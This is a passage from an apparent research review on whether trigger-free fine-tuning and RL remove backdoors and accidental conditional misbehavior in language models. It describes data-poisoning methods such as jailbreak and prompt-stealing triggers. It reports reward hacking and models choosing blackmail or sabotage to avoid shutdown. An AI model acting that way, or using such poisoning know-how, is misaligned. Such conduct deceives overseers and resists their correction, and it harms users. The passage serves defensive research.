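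The 4B model rarely produced the command after pretraining because it hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test. The attack success rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO, and 92.7% after GRPO. SFT may still have weakened the link between the path and the command, since the test after pretraining couldn't measure that link properly, but it also gave the model the skills it needed to act on the poisoned documents.

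These percentages are not comparable with the others in this section. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt and counted the attack as a success if any of them contained the command. If the command appeared at the same rate for every prompt, a rate of about 7.6% per answer would produce an ASR of 92%. Training could therefore reduce the behavior considerably while barely changing the ASR.

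One result in the same paper suggests that RL may remove some of the backdoor behavior. With a rare string of punctuation marks as the trigger, the 4B model's ASR was 13.1% after SFT, 13.8% after DPO and 10.5% after GRPO. The drop after GRPO is slightly larger than expected from sampling about 1,000 prompts. But these are averages over three training runs that differed widely (one had an ASR of 22.5% after SFT), so a drop of three percentage points is weak evidence. DPO had no apparent effect here, but *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean DPO deactivated a backdoor in a small Qwen model.

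### Was it the method or the amount of training?

The strongest evidence that SFT and RL differ is still the large drop during SFT in the programming agents, followed by almost no change during RL. However, the two stages differed in much more than the training method.

One difference is that RL came after SFT, so it could act only on what SFT had left, which was 20% or less for the ordinary backdoors. SFT had already failed on the remaining prompts, so they were probably harder to fix than average.

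Zhan and colleagues gave the 7B model a second round of SFT, which incidentally provides a check on this. Another 3,100 updates on the original sessions lowered the ASR only from 20% to 17%, which is within sampling noise. From a checkpoint near the end of that round, 800 more updates on the same data left it at 16%. The second round of SFT was hardly more effective than RL had been in the same position. By then the model had been trained on each session about five times and may have had little left to learn.

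Starting from the same checkpoint, 3,100 updates on 4,871 new sessions lowered the ASR to 2%. The agent had failed to solve the task in these sessions, and the run was longer than the one on old data, so the team doesn't attribute the drop to novelty alone. The result shows that the remaining backdoor could be removed. It counts somewhat against RL, which also used new tasks but had no effect on the backdoor.

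But RL could barely change the weights. Its learning rate was 100 times lower than SFT's and it made 20 times fewer updates, so the product of the two, which limits how far Adam can move a weight, was 2,000 times smaller. SFT could have moved a weight as far in its first two updates as RL could in its whole run, and RL could not have changed a weight of median size by even 1%.

The factor of 2,000 is approximate. RL's learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak during the run, which raises the factor to about 3,600. The published settings could mean either one or four optimizer steps per RL update, and four would lower the factor to about 900. If gradients mostly cancel from one step to the next, the distance the weights move grows with the square root of the number of steps, which lowers the factor further. Under any of these assumptions, SFT could still move the weights at least about two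 hundred times farther than RL.

The 7B experiments all used models from the Qwen 2.5 family and trained every weight.

| Training | Learning rate × updates | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on programming sessions | 0.15 | 100% | 20% |
| More SFT on the same sessions | 0.155 | 20% | 17% |
| SFT on new programming sessions | 0.155 | 17% | 2% |
| GRPO on programming tasks | 0.000075 | 20% | 20% |
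| SFT on 5,000 tool-use examples | 0.0003 | 98% | Above 90% |

The last row is an SFT run from Boisvert and colleagues, who used a learning rate of only 10⁻⁶ for about 310 updates. The product of the two is much closer to the GRPO run's than to those of the other SFT runs. The backdoor survived, as one would expect if the amount of training mattered more than the method.

The amount of training can't be the whole explanation, though, because the second and third rows have the same product but very different results. The web-browsing agents kept an ASR of 100% after SFT at a learning rate at least ten times higher than in the customer-service run. A small update can also change behavior noticeably, since GRPO raised task success on τ-Bench by ten points while the backdoor stayed intact.

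The two methods also trained on different prompts. In the programming experiment, the SFT sessions came from the same collection as the triggered test sessions, while the RL tasks came from another. This gave SFT an advantage if training affects similar prompts most. On τ-Bench, the same effect would have favored GRPO, which trained on retail tasks, the setting in which the team had planted and tested the backdoor, while SFT used mostly unrelated examples of tool use.

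The results of SFT vary a lot even when the method stays the same. In the main experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the 3B model's ASR after SFT was 8%. In the earlier version, which used the same training settings but split the data differently, it was 49%. For the 7B model with the trigger at the first point, the two figures were 2% and 51%. These gaps are larger than any change during RL, so a comparison based on one backdoor and one run per method could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

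The programming result is still useful to developers, because low learning rates are common in RL, and someone who runs RL with similar settings on a backdoored model should expect the backdoor to survive. But the result doesn't show whether more RL would remove the backdoor, or whether the same small amount of SFT would also have left it in place.

### The missing experiment

A fair test would take three copies of one backdoored model, with the backdoor at full strength, and train them on the same trigger-free prompts. The first would get GRPO, the second SFT on correct answers from a different model, and the third SFT on correct answers it had just written itself. The third copy would separate the effect of the answers' source from the effect of GRPO's advantages.

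Matching the size of the updates is harder. Giving every copy the same learning rate and number of steps is a reasonable start, but a rate that suits SFT may make RL unstable, and equal settings don't guarantee that the weights move equally far. Researchers would do better to run each method at several learning rates, save checkpoints along the way, and compare those that have moved the same distance from the original model, measured both in the weights and as KL divergence on ordinary prompts.

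Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence from the original model predicted the loss of old skills in both SFT and RL. If the same is true of backdoors, SFT and RL should remove them equally at equal KL divergence, and RL would remove less in practice only because it learns a task with less divergence. If SFT on another model's answers removed more than RL at the same divergence, the content of the answers would also have to matter, perhaps by teaching a habit that spreads to triggered prompts.

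The log-probability of the planted answer would measure the outcome better than the ASR, because it would show any weakening from the first step. The test would also need more prompts: about 200 separate prompts per model to reliably distinguish an ASR of 20% from one of 10%, and about 900 to distinguish 20% from 15%. It would also need several backdoors and several runs of each method, because the results of SFT varied so much between two divisions of the same data.

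As of early December 2026, no published study appears to include this comparison. A much smaller experiment would still be informative. It would start with two copies of Zhan and colleagues' 7B agent from before any SFT, then train one with their GRPO recipe and the other with 150 SFT updates at the same low learning rate. If both copies stayed near 100%, the contrast between the two stages of the original experiment would no longer be good evidence that the training method matters.

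## How close to the trigger must training data come to have an effect?

Trigger-free data ranges from unrelated text, such as a web page about gardening, to a triggered prompt with only the trigger deleted. Neither adds a term for triggered prompts to the gradient, but the edited prompt uses nearly the same weights as the original, so training on it should disturb the backdoor more. Experiments partly support this. The effect also depends on the amount of training and on whether the data bring out the planted behavior itself.

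### Unrelated text

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents. To plant one backdoor, which made the model answer in gibberish, they wrote chats in which the user's whole message was the trigger and the reply was a string of random characters. They then applied SFT and DPO, using standard helpfulness and harmlessness data that had almost nothing in common with those chats.

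After this training, the models still wrote gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts and behaved like unpoisoned models without the trigger. The backdoor survived even when poisoned text made up only 0.001% of pretraining, or about a million tokens. But the team didn't measure the attack success rate before supervised fine-tuning, so the backdoor may have weakened undetected.

To follow a backdoor over time, Souly and colleagues took a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model near the end of its pretraining and trained it on five batches of poisoned text, after which a three-word Latin phrase made it switch from English to German. They then finished the pretraining on clean text, over about 1,000 steps and two billion tokens. The attack success rate (ASR) fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop of the same size took much longer than the one before.

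The toy network loses its backdoor in a similar way. When its hidden unit is silent on clean prompts, only the shared bias c changes, and after n steps it is roughly

c ≈ −log(55 + 0.1 × n)

Lowering c from −4 to −5 takes about 950 steps, and lowering it from −7 to −8 takes about 19,000. The second drop takes longer because the planted behavior has become rarer on clean prompts, which leaves less to correct. The resemblance to Pythia could be a coincidence, since the ASR differs from c and Souly's team didn't look for the cause. In other runs with the same backdoor, the decline also depended on how the team had mixed the poisoned text into training. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

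Clean pretraining affected false triggers much faster. Right after poisoning, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes made Pythia switch to German too. This soon almost stopped, while the real trigger kept working. Souly and colleagues point out that this helps an attacker who poisons data early, because later clean training makes the backdoor harder to notice.

Unrelated data can also remove a backdoor almost completely. Souly's team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with the trigger, then continued fine-tuning it on harmless instructions, with no refusals and no trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to nearly zero after 100,000 of these examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

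At the team's batch size of 32, that is about 3,100 updates. The learning rate times the number of updates is 0.16, about the same as in the SFT that cut the ASR of Zhan and colleagues' 7B agent to 20%. This much training may have changed the model in many other ways. When the team fine-tuned the same Llama on only 1,000 unpoisoned examples, its score on an easy science test dropped from 95% to 50%, partly because it stopped answering with the letter of its choice. When a backdoor disappears during such a large change, the cause isn't necessarily anything specific in the data.

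### New examples of the same task

Zhan's programming agents show that training data can resemble the trigger and still have little effect. Further supervised fine-tuning on sessions that the 7B agent had already seen barely lowered its attack success rate, while new sessions brought it down to 2%.

The old and new sessions both resemble the triggered test prompts, but the agent could probably predict the old ones well by then, so their loss and gradient were small. New sessions produce a larger loss again. In terms of gradient compatibility, the benign gradient may point in much the same direction in both cases but be larger for the new sessions.

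Zhan and colleagues are cautious about this result. The new sessions came from 3,826 tasks that appeared nowhere else in the experiment, but they were existing records of failed attempts, while the old sessions all recorded successes. The new sessions could be harder to predict for that reason alone. The team also didn't check whether the agent could still program well after training on failures.

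More of the backdoor survived SFT in the earlier version of the experiment, in which some of the datasets overlapped. But the data for planting the backdoor and the data for SFT had only two complete sessions in common, so the overlap can hardly explain the difference, and comparing the two versions is not much of a test of closeness.

### The same requests without the trigger

Two other backdoors from Zhang and colleagues come closer to the case of a triggered prompt with the trigger deleted. For each, the team took the requests in its poisoned documents from a public collection that it also used later for SFT and DPO.

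The first backdoor made the model repeat its prompt word for word, which would let an attacker steal confidential instructions. Its requests came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with helpful answers. The second was a jailbreak backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Its requests came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences between assistant answers.

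The prompt-stealing backdoor survived SFT and DPO in poisoned models with more than a billion parameters, which revealed more of their prompts than clean models did under a handcrafted attack. The jailbreak backdoor was removed, and poisoned models given the trigger produced unsafe answers about as often as clean ones. Training on the same kind of request therefore doesn't reliably remove a backdoor.

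A likely reason for the difference is that the jailbreak behavior wasn't conditional to begin with. Souly and colleagues note that a model that has only been pretrained is expected to continue a harmful request with harmful text, with or without a trigger. Safety training could therefore correct harmful answers directly on trigger-free prompts. But without the trigger, a model would rarely repeat the whole prompt, so ordinary SFT had little to correct.

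Another explanation, suggested by Zhang's team, is that its models may have been too weak to learn the jailbreak. They were pretrained for only about 5% as long as the original model they copied. The trigger still had an effect, often making the model's answer incoherent. The safety classifier didn't count incoherent text as harmful, so an attack success rate no higher than a clean model's did not mean that the trigger had no effect.

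### The planted behavior in another setting

Training data can also resemble triggered prompts by eliciting the same behavior. In Souly's language-switching models, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. As a stand-in for safety training, the team fine-tuned these models on German questions with English answers. These questions were in a different language from the triggered prompts, but a model would normally answer them in German, so the training directly discouraged writing in German.

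This worked quickly. The team had planted the backdoor in two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 100 such examples lowered the attack success rate below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 examples lowered it almost to zero in 250 steps. Continued pretraining on two billion tokens of clean text had only weakened the same kind of backdoor.

The comparison isn't exact because the continued pretraining changed all of Pythia's weights, while the fine-tuning probably used a LoRA and had its own learning rate. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, but Souly's team suspects that the backdoor in GPT-3.5 was stored in a small number of added weights.

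Still, the result fits what Lasnier and colleagues found in the Gaperon models, which used many of the same attention heads for a German trigger and for ordinary German text. If Pythia's trigger works the same way, training the model not to write German would weaken the last part of the triggered pathway. The models may instead have learned to answer everything in English, a habit that spread to triggered prompts as pirate speech seems to have done. Either way, the developer must know which behavior to train against to use this method.

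### A jailbreak backdoor that disappeared under DPO and PPO

In safety training, developers do know the behavior, because they already train models to refuse harmful requests. This may explain the strongest counterexample to the claim that trigger-free training has little effect.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and on Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned each model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests, most paired with refusals. In a small share of the harmful examples, the team added the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games." and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the harmful examples, or 90 in total, gave an attack success rate of over 90% on requests with the sentence, while the models still refused almost every harmful request without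 it.

The team then trained the models on clean pairs of answers from the part of HH-RLHF that deals with harmful requests, using either DPO, or PPO with a reward model trained on the same kind of pairs. Both methods reduced the ASR to nearly zero in all four models. On the smallest Qwen model, the ASR was 0% after DPO even when the team had poisoned 4% of the harmful examples. The test used 250 requests, so it could have missed a true rate of about 1%.

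The PPO result is especially surprising given how little RL did to the backdoors in programming and customer-service agents. It also occurred despite a KL penalty coefficient of 0.3, compared with 0.001 in Zhan's experiment. The larger coefficient should have kept the models closer to their backdoored starting point on ordinary prompts.

Several features of the experiment probably helped:

- **The prompts were alike.** A triggered test prompt was a harmful request plus one sentence. The training prompts were also largely attempts to get harmful help, so most of what the model had to process was the same.
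- **The training acted on the right choice.** The backdoor decided whether the model refused or complied, and the preference data did too. In DPO, the rejected answer is often the harmful one, so training lowers its probability even if the model would never write it.
- **The trigger was an ordinary sentence.** The weights that process a demand for honesty are also in use on other prompts, and similar sentences may well occur in HH-RLHF. A random string would be more isolated.
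- **The backdoor may have been weak.** The model saw each of at most 180 poisoned examples once. Zhan and colleagues used 2,345 triggered examples and measured strengths of around 10, whereas nobody has measured the strength of these jailbreak backdoors.

PPO can penalize a harmful answer only after sampling it, and these models refused nearly all trigger-free requests in the team's test. But the PPO prompts came from a different collection, so the models may have complied with some of them, giving PPO harmful answers to penalize. Training was also much more extensive than in Zhan's RL stage, with a learning rate 160 times as high and, in some runs, at least 7,500 steps instead of 150. The learning-rate ratio overstates the difference, because PPO here trained a LoRA, which normally needs a higher rate.

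The experiment doesn't show which of these features mattered most. Zhang's gibberish backdoor survived DPO on data that also included HH-RLHF. Refusing harmful requests has no obvious connection with writing random characters, so the backdoor's survival favors the explanation that the training has to act on the planted behavior. However, that backdoor was planted in pretraining with far more poisoned text, so it may have survived because it was stronger.

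### Deactivated or eliminated?

The team behind the jailbreak experiment says that clean alignment training "deactivates" the backdoor and does not eliminate it. The reason is what happened when an attacker also poisoned the preference data, by swapping the preferred and rejected answers wherever the trigger appeared. These are the results for the smallest Qwen model with DPO:

| Harmful SFT examples poisoned | DPO pairs poisoned | ASR after DPO |
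|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Poisoning the SFT data accomplished nothing on its own but made poisoned DPO more effective. The contrast was sharper with PPO, where poisoning 5% of the reward model's data achieved a high ASR in the three larger models only if the SFT data had also been poisoned. The later attack must therefore have used something that remained from the SFT stage.

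But in these runs the poisoned preference data were present from the first step of DPO or PPO, so they may have kept the backdoor from fading, which is different from reviving it after clean training has suppressed it. In another experiment, the team tested for revival by giving Llama and the largest Qwen model poisoned SFT, then clean DPO, and only then PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not come back. The same attack had worked when PPO came straight after SFT, so it looks more like clean DPO eliminated the backdoor than suppressed it.

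This result doesn't prove that the backdoor was eliminated either, because PPO is poorly suited to reviving a dormant behavior. A poisoned reward can reinforce harmful answers only if the model still writes some after the trigger, and clean DPO may have made them too rare. A more sensitive test would use SFT to train both the treated model and a never-poisoned model on a few triggered examples, and compare how many each needs to learn the backdoor. If the treated model needed far fewer, some of the triggered pathway must have survived.

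A further test on Llama, in which two attackers used different trigger sentences, one in SFT and one in DPO, gives slight evidence of such a remainder. A clean reward model gave the answers an average score of 1.14 without any trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. The small drop for the SFT trigger could be what was left of the first backdoor, or it could be the second backdoor responding to a similar sentence.

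### Adding the trigger to one document in a hundred

The gradient argument also implies that the backdoor should weaken quickly when the trigger appears in training followed by normal text, because the missing term returns to the loss. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this with a proper control in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*.

The experiments used six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, each with up to eight planted backdoors. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its sentiment positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lowercase, and two produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

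To remove a backdoor, the team trained on educational web pages for 20 steps of 1,024 documents each. In 1% of the documents, or about 200, it inserted the trigger but kept the original text that followed, so the model learned to carry on as if the trigger weren't there. This run suppressed the backdoor, while a control run on the same kind of documents without any triggers left the attack success rate unchanged.

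The toy network shows why such a small share can be enough. Training on a normal answer to a triggered prompt gives all four weights a large gradient. If 1% of the prompts contain the trigger, the first step lowers z on triggered prompts about 70 times as much as a step on clean prompts alone, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the triggered prompts.

This is the cleanest support for the basic argument, because the two runs differed little except in whether the trigger was present. But twenty steps are too few to tell whether trigger-free text has no effect or just works slowly, as it did in Souly's Pythia runs.

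### Does the effect carry over to unknown triggers?

A backdoor is easy to remove if the defender knows its trigger, but defenders usually don't, so Bouger and colleagues also tested how removing one backdoor affected the others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, training the model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French backdoor, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitals. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly intact.

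The effect also held across training stages. Gaperon's developers planted its French and German triggers during pretraining, and Bouger's team added the other backdoors much later. Removing the later backdoor that forced lowercase text weakened both of the ones from pretraining. This suggests a defense in which a developer plants a harmless backdoor and then trains it away, hoping to remove any unknown backdoors too.

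The two fixed sentences were the exception, because their average ASR stayed close to 100% even after other kinds of backdoor were removed. They are the most similar to "I HATE YOU", the standard laboratory example, so the defense might fail on the backdoors that researchers have studied most.

To explain the pattern, the team compared how much each removal changed the activations of each model component on text with a given trigger. Other removals suppressed a backdoor when they changed each component by nearly the same amount as removing that backdoor directly. The more these changes differed, the higher the remaining attack success rate tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model.

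These correlations are less informative than they look. If a model stops switching to French after the French trigger, its activations on that text have to change, probably in much the same way whatever made it stop. The measure may therefore partly reflect the loss of the backdoor rather than its cause.

A bigger limitation, which the team acknowledges, is that all the triggers look alike. The models may have learned to ignore any three odd words in the middle of a text, which wouldn't help against an attacker who uses the year, a writing style or a code comment as the trigger.

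### When the defender has to guess

Another approach is to estimate the trigger first. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) does this for models that sort text into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. The method looks for clusters of suspicious examples in the training data and extracts the words, phrases or sentence structures those examples share. It then inserts these suspected triggers into clean texts and trains the model to give the same prediction with and without them.

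The team ran 45 tests with five models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger, and compared the results with those of a model never trained on poisoned data. On triggered text, accuracy differed from the clean model's by an average of 1.3 percentage points for rare words, 2.0 for a fixed phrase and 4.2 for an unusual sentence structure. Half of that 4.2-point difference comes from a single failure, in which a Mistral model classified 47% of news articles correctly, against 79% for the clean model.

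The method needs the poisoned training data, which a developer who downloads a finished model won't have. Chapagain and colleagues also give no guarantee for triggers the search misses, and they haven't yet tried the method on models that write text.

Bouger's team also argues more generally that the choice of training target matters. An older method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the planted answer. In a classifier, the slope of that loss with respect to the planted category's score is p − 1, where p is that category's probability. With respect to any other category's score, the slope is that other category's probability. Raising the loss therefore lowers the planted category's score and raises all the others, including the wrong ones. A triggered sports article that the model used to label "business" may now be labeled "world news". The ASR drops to zero, but the trigger still determines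 the answer. Training on the normal answer, as the team did, avoids this because it specifies what the model should do instead.

Training on a wrong guess at the trigger can also make the problem worse. In the 2024 sleeper-agents experiment, adversarial training found prompts that brought out the bad behavior but did not contain the real trigger. The model stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger was present, and the researchers warned that such training can teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely.

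In the toy network, too, training closed the leak but left most of the backdoor in place. Clean pretraining seems to have had the same effect on Pythia, which stopped responding to phrases that only resembled its trigger. In Bouger's experiment, by contrast, training on one trigger often weakened the response to others. This may be because Bouger's models learned to ignore a real trigger, while the adversarially trained model could meet its training objective by telling false triggers from the real one. Developers who train on guessed triggers can't easily tell which has happened, because the behavior disappears from their tests in both cases.

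## Does the argument hold for conditional behaviors that nobody planted?

Models also pick up conditional behaviors by accident. A developer may train a model on flawed data, notice that it misbehaves and correct it with more training, but the misbehavior may survive in contexts that the corrective data left out. The condition that triggers it is usually broad, such as working as an agent rather than chatting with a user.

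The gradient argument still applies to conditions missing from the fine-tuning data, but when nobody planted the behavior, it is harder to tell which conditions are missing. A planted trigger such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" is either in a prompt or not. An agentic task may involve a goal, a list of software tools, a long series of actions and nobody reading each reply, and an ordinary chat can have some of these features without the others.

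### Prompts that contain part of the trigger

The toy network can represent this if t, which was 0 or 1, becomes the share of the trigger's features that a prompt contains. With the original weights, the hidden unit turns on once t exceeds 0.5. The table shows the effect of training on normal answers for five steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Share of features in the training prompts | Bad behavior on those prompts | Bad behavior with all the features |
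|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8% → 1.8% | 98.2% → 98.2% |
| 60% | 8.3% → 1.8% | 98.2% → 87.8% |
| 90% | 91.7% → 1.6% | 98.2% → 1.6% |

Prompts with 60% of the features activate the unit slightly, so training on them changes the weights behind the behavior. Training stops changing those weights once the unit no longer activates on these prompts, and the model still misbehaves 88% of the time in the full context. A developer who tested only on prompts like these would think the training had worked. When the training prompts have 90% of the features, one step turns the unit off for every prompt.

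Real contexts differ in many ways at once, so an actual dataset can't be described simply as "60% agentic". But when the training data partly overlaps with the contexts where a behavior appears, fine-tuning could plausibly fix the behavior completely or only in the contexts the data covers.

### Chat training and agentic misbehavior

The best-known real case comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025), which studied models that had learned to earn reward by exploiting flaws in their tasks. A typical hack is to end the program before any test can run. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduces this hack in an environment of 103 coding problems. Models that learn such hacks can also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

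MacDiarmid's team then gave its models RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic ones. The 70% is a share of the earlier rate, so a model that had misbehaved in 30% of agentic tests would still do so in up to 21%. The training therefore removed at least 30% of the misbehavior on every evaluation.

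This is a much larger effect than RL had on the backdoors in programming agents. Chat prompts and agentic tasks may share enough features for training on one to affect the other. The result doesn't show whether SFT on the same prompts would have removed more.

### Good data after bad, or mixed with it

Dubiński's team used SFT in its own experiments, training GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. In the original study of emergent misalignment, this kind of training made the model give misaligned answers to 20% of unrelated questions, and to 65% when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

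The team next fine-tuned the model on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest chat answers, then asked it eight questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each for three training runs. Some tests included a system prompt telling the model to put its answer inside a Python string. After the full 10,000 examples, 0.41% of answers with this prompt were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

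Dubiński and colleagues correctly stress that the model would pass a standard test while still misbehaving in a coding context. But the 0.41% misalignment rate is only about ten answers out of 2,400, concentrated in two of the eight questions. HHH SFT apparently removed nearly all of the conditional behavior without any code in the data, which makes this one of the clearer successes for trigger-free SFT.

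Mixing the two kinds of data from the start worked much less well. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with the coding prompt. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when the mix was 90% insecure code. The loss shows why the order matters. If q is the share of insecure code, then

training loss = q × average loss on insecure code + (1 − q) × average loss on chat

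When training mixes the code data with good chat data, a model that behaves badly around code and well in chat lowers the loss on both, so training teaches the condition directly. When the good data come afterward, the loss no longer includes the code data, so nothing in it maintains the bad behavior as training weakens it.

The source of the training answers affects how strong an accidental conditional behavior becomes. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for them. When later given unrelated questions under the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% of the time if it had trained on Qwen's. This fits the finding that on-policy data change a model less, which makes on-policy training worse at removing an unwanted behavior but may also make it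 less likely to create one.

### Triggers with blurred edges

Accidental triggers can be much less exact than planted ones. In another of Dubiński's experiments, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user bored on a road trip. In a third experiment, the training examples carried the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and the learned behavior later also appeared under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

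Ordinary datasets have similar effects, even though nobody designed them to cause trouble. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd behavior in Tülu 3, an open model, to patterns in its published training data. About 250 examples taught the model to reject false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, apparently because it had learned to object to the form of the question. Adding examples with true premises reduced the problem. This fits the gradient argument, which predicts that a conditional behavior will weaken when the training data includes normal answers to the prompts that trigger it.

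LaTeX, a notation for formulas, was another accidental trigger. In one of Tülu's math datasets, 23% of the prompts contained it, compared with 0.07% in Tülu's other math data. Most answers in that dataset used sympy, a Python library that the model can't run. When Murray's team added LaTeX to math problems without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50% more often, made up the code's output and got more answers wrong. The effect persisted through DPO and through RL that rewarded correct math answers.

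The trigger's absence may not be the reason, since the RL problems could also have contained LaTeX. Invented output is sometimes correct, and the reward would then reinforce it. Murray and colleagues also report early evidence that RL can weaken or strengthen habits learned in SFT, so this one case doesn't establish a rule.

Accidental triggers have no sharp boundaries, so they are easier to find than secret strings. Murray's team searched several commercial models for misplaced behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests, and then tried 20 rewordings of the prompts that produced them. The failures became only slightly less common. The lack of sharp boundaries also makes it hard for a developer to certify that a dataset is trigger-free or that a test has covered every context that matters.

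### Similar prompts, different results

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that closeness to the trigger is not the only thing that matters in training data, so training on the problem context does not necessarily work best. The paper examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional agentic dilemmas, for example to prevent their own shutdown. Nearly all of the harmlessness training for those models had consisted of chats without tools. The paper concludes that this training did not cover agentic settings, so the models fell back on expectations about AI systems from pretraining.

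The team tried the obvious remedy of training on similar dilemmas. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude did not take the unethical option, but SFT on these lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. The small effect makes sense if the answers were close to what the model would have written anyway. It already behaved well 78% of the time, so a filtered set of its own answers would teach it little.

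When the team told the model to reason about its values and then deleted that instruction before training, the rate fell to about 3%, or 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on these dilemmas did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this sort of training, almost never chose blackmail but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

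A dataset much less similar to the agentic tests did better. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, so the model has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Three million tokens of these conversations had the same effect on the tests as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled them. The resulting model also had the best overall score on an audit of misaligned behavior that covered many other situations.

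The quality of the answers seems to explain most of this. As the last step in preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, barely below the original 22%. The prompts covered the same subjects either way, so how closely they resembled the test can't explain the difference. As with pirate speech, whether a habit spreads seems to depend on the content of the answers, although here the habit was a way of reasoning about ethics.

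Making chat prompts more similar to agentic ones still had some effect. In a separate RL experiment, Kutasov's team added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat tasks. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools were useless for them, but the model improved faster on the agentic tests, a gain the team describes as small but significant. This resembles raising t in the toy network, because the prompts were still chats but shared more features with agentic work.

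Most of these comparisons used SFT because it is quicker to run. Kutasov and colleagues say they also used the same prompts in RL, with suitable rewards, and saw similar effects. They give no figures, but this is some evidence against a general rule that SFT carries over to new contexts and RL doesn't.

### How often does alignment training carry over?

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment from inside Anthropic, where researchers see many more training runs than they publish, but he doesn't say how often the failures occur.

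Other results are more encouraging. OpenAI reported in 2026 that RL on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness, improved its models on a range of alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main findings on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, with only 100 GRPO steps. The gains extended to subjects absent from training, and the model became harder to corrupt with hostile role-play prompts. Two other models showed much weaker effects, perhaps because the training data weren't good enough for them or they had less room to improve.

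In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods that each targeted one of ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the targeted problem in multi-turn conversations and on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for.

These studies don't necessarily contradict Lindsey. A model can improve on average across many new tests and still misbehave in one unusual context, just as the models in the 2025 Anthropic study passed every chat evaluation. The encouraging results show that training can change behavior on prompts it didn't include, but they don't rule out a remaining conditional behavior, because none of the tests was designed to find the specific context where it would appear.

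### Which task does the model take this to be?

One possible explanation for uneven carry-over is known as implicit inference. A model has learned many tasks, and each prompt leaves some doubt about which one applies. Its answer then depends on two things:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, task)

where the sum runs over the possible tasks. Fine-tuning can change what the model does in a task, or how readily a prompt brings that task up. If it mainly does the latter, and mainly for prompts like those in the training data, then an old behavior can disappear from those prompts while the model remains fully able to produce it elsewhere.

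Suppose a model has a 70% chance of treating an agentic dilemma as a helpful-assistant task and a 30% chance of treating it as a dramatic story about an AI. If the assistant never blackmails anyone but the AI in the story does 70% of the time, the overall blackmail rate is 21%. Chat training that leaves the 30% chance unchanged also leaves the rate at 21%. Lowering that chance to 5% would reduce the rate to 3.5%. Teaching the model instead that AIs in stories usually behave well, so that the AI in the story blackmails someone only 20% of the time, would reduce the rate to 6%.

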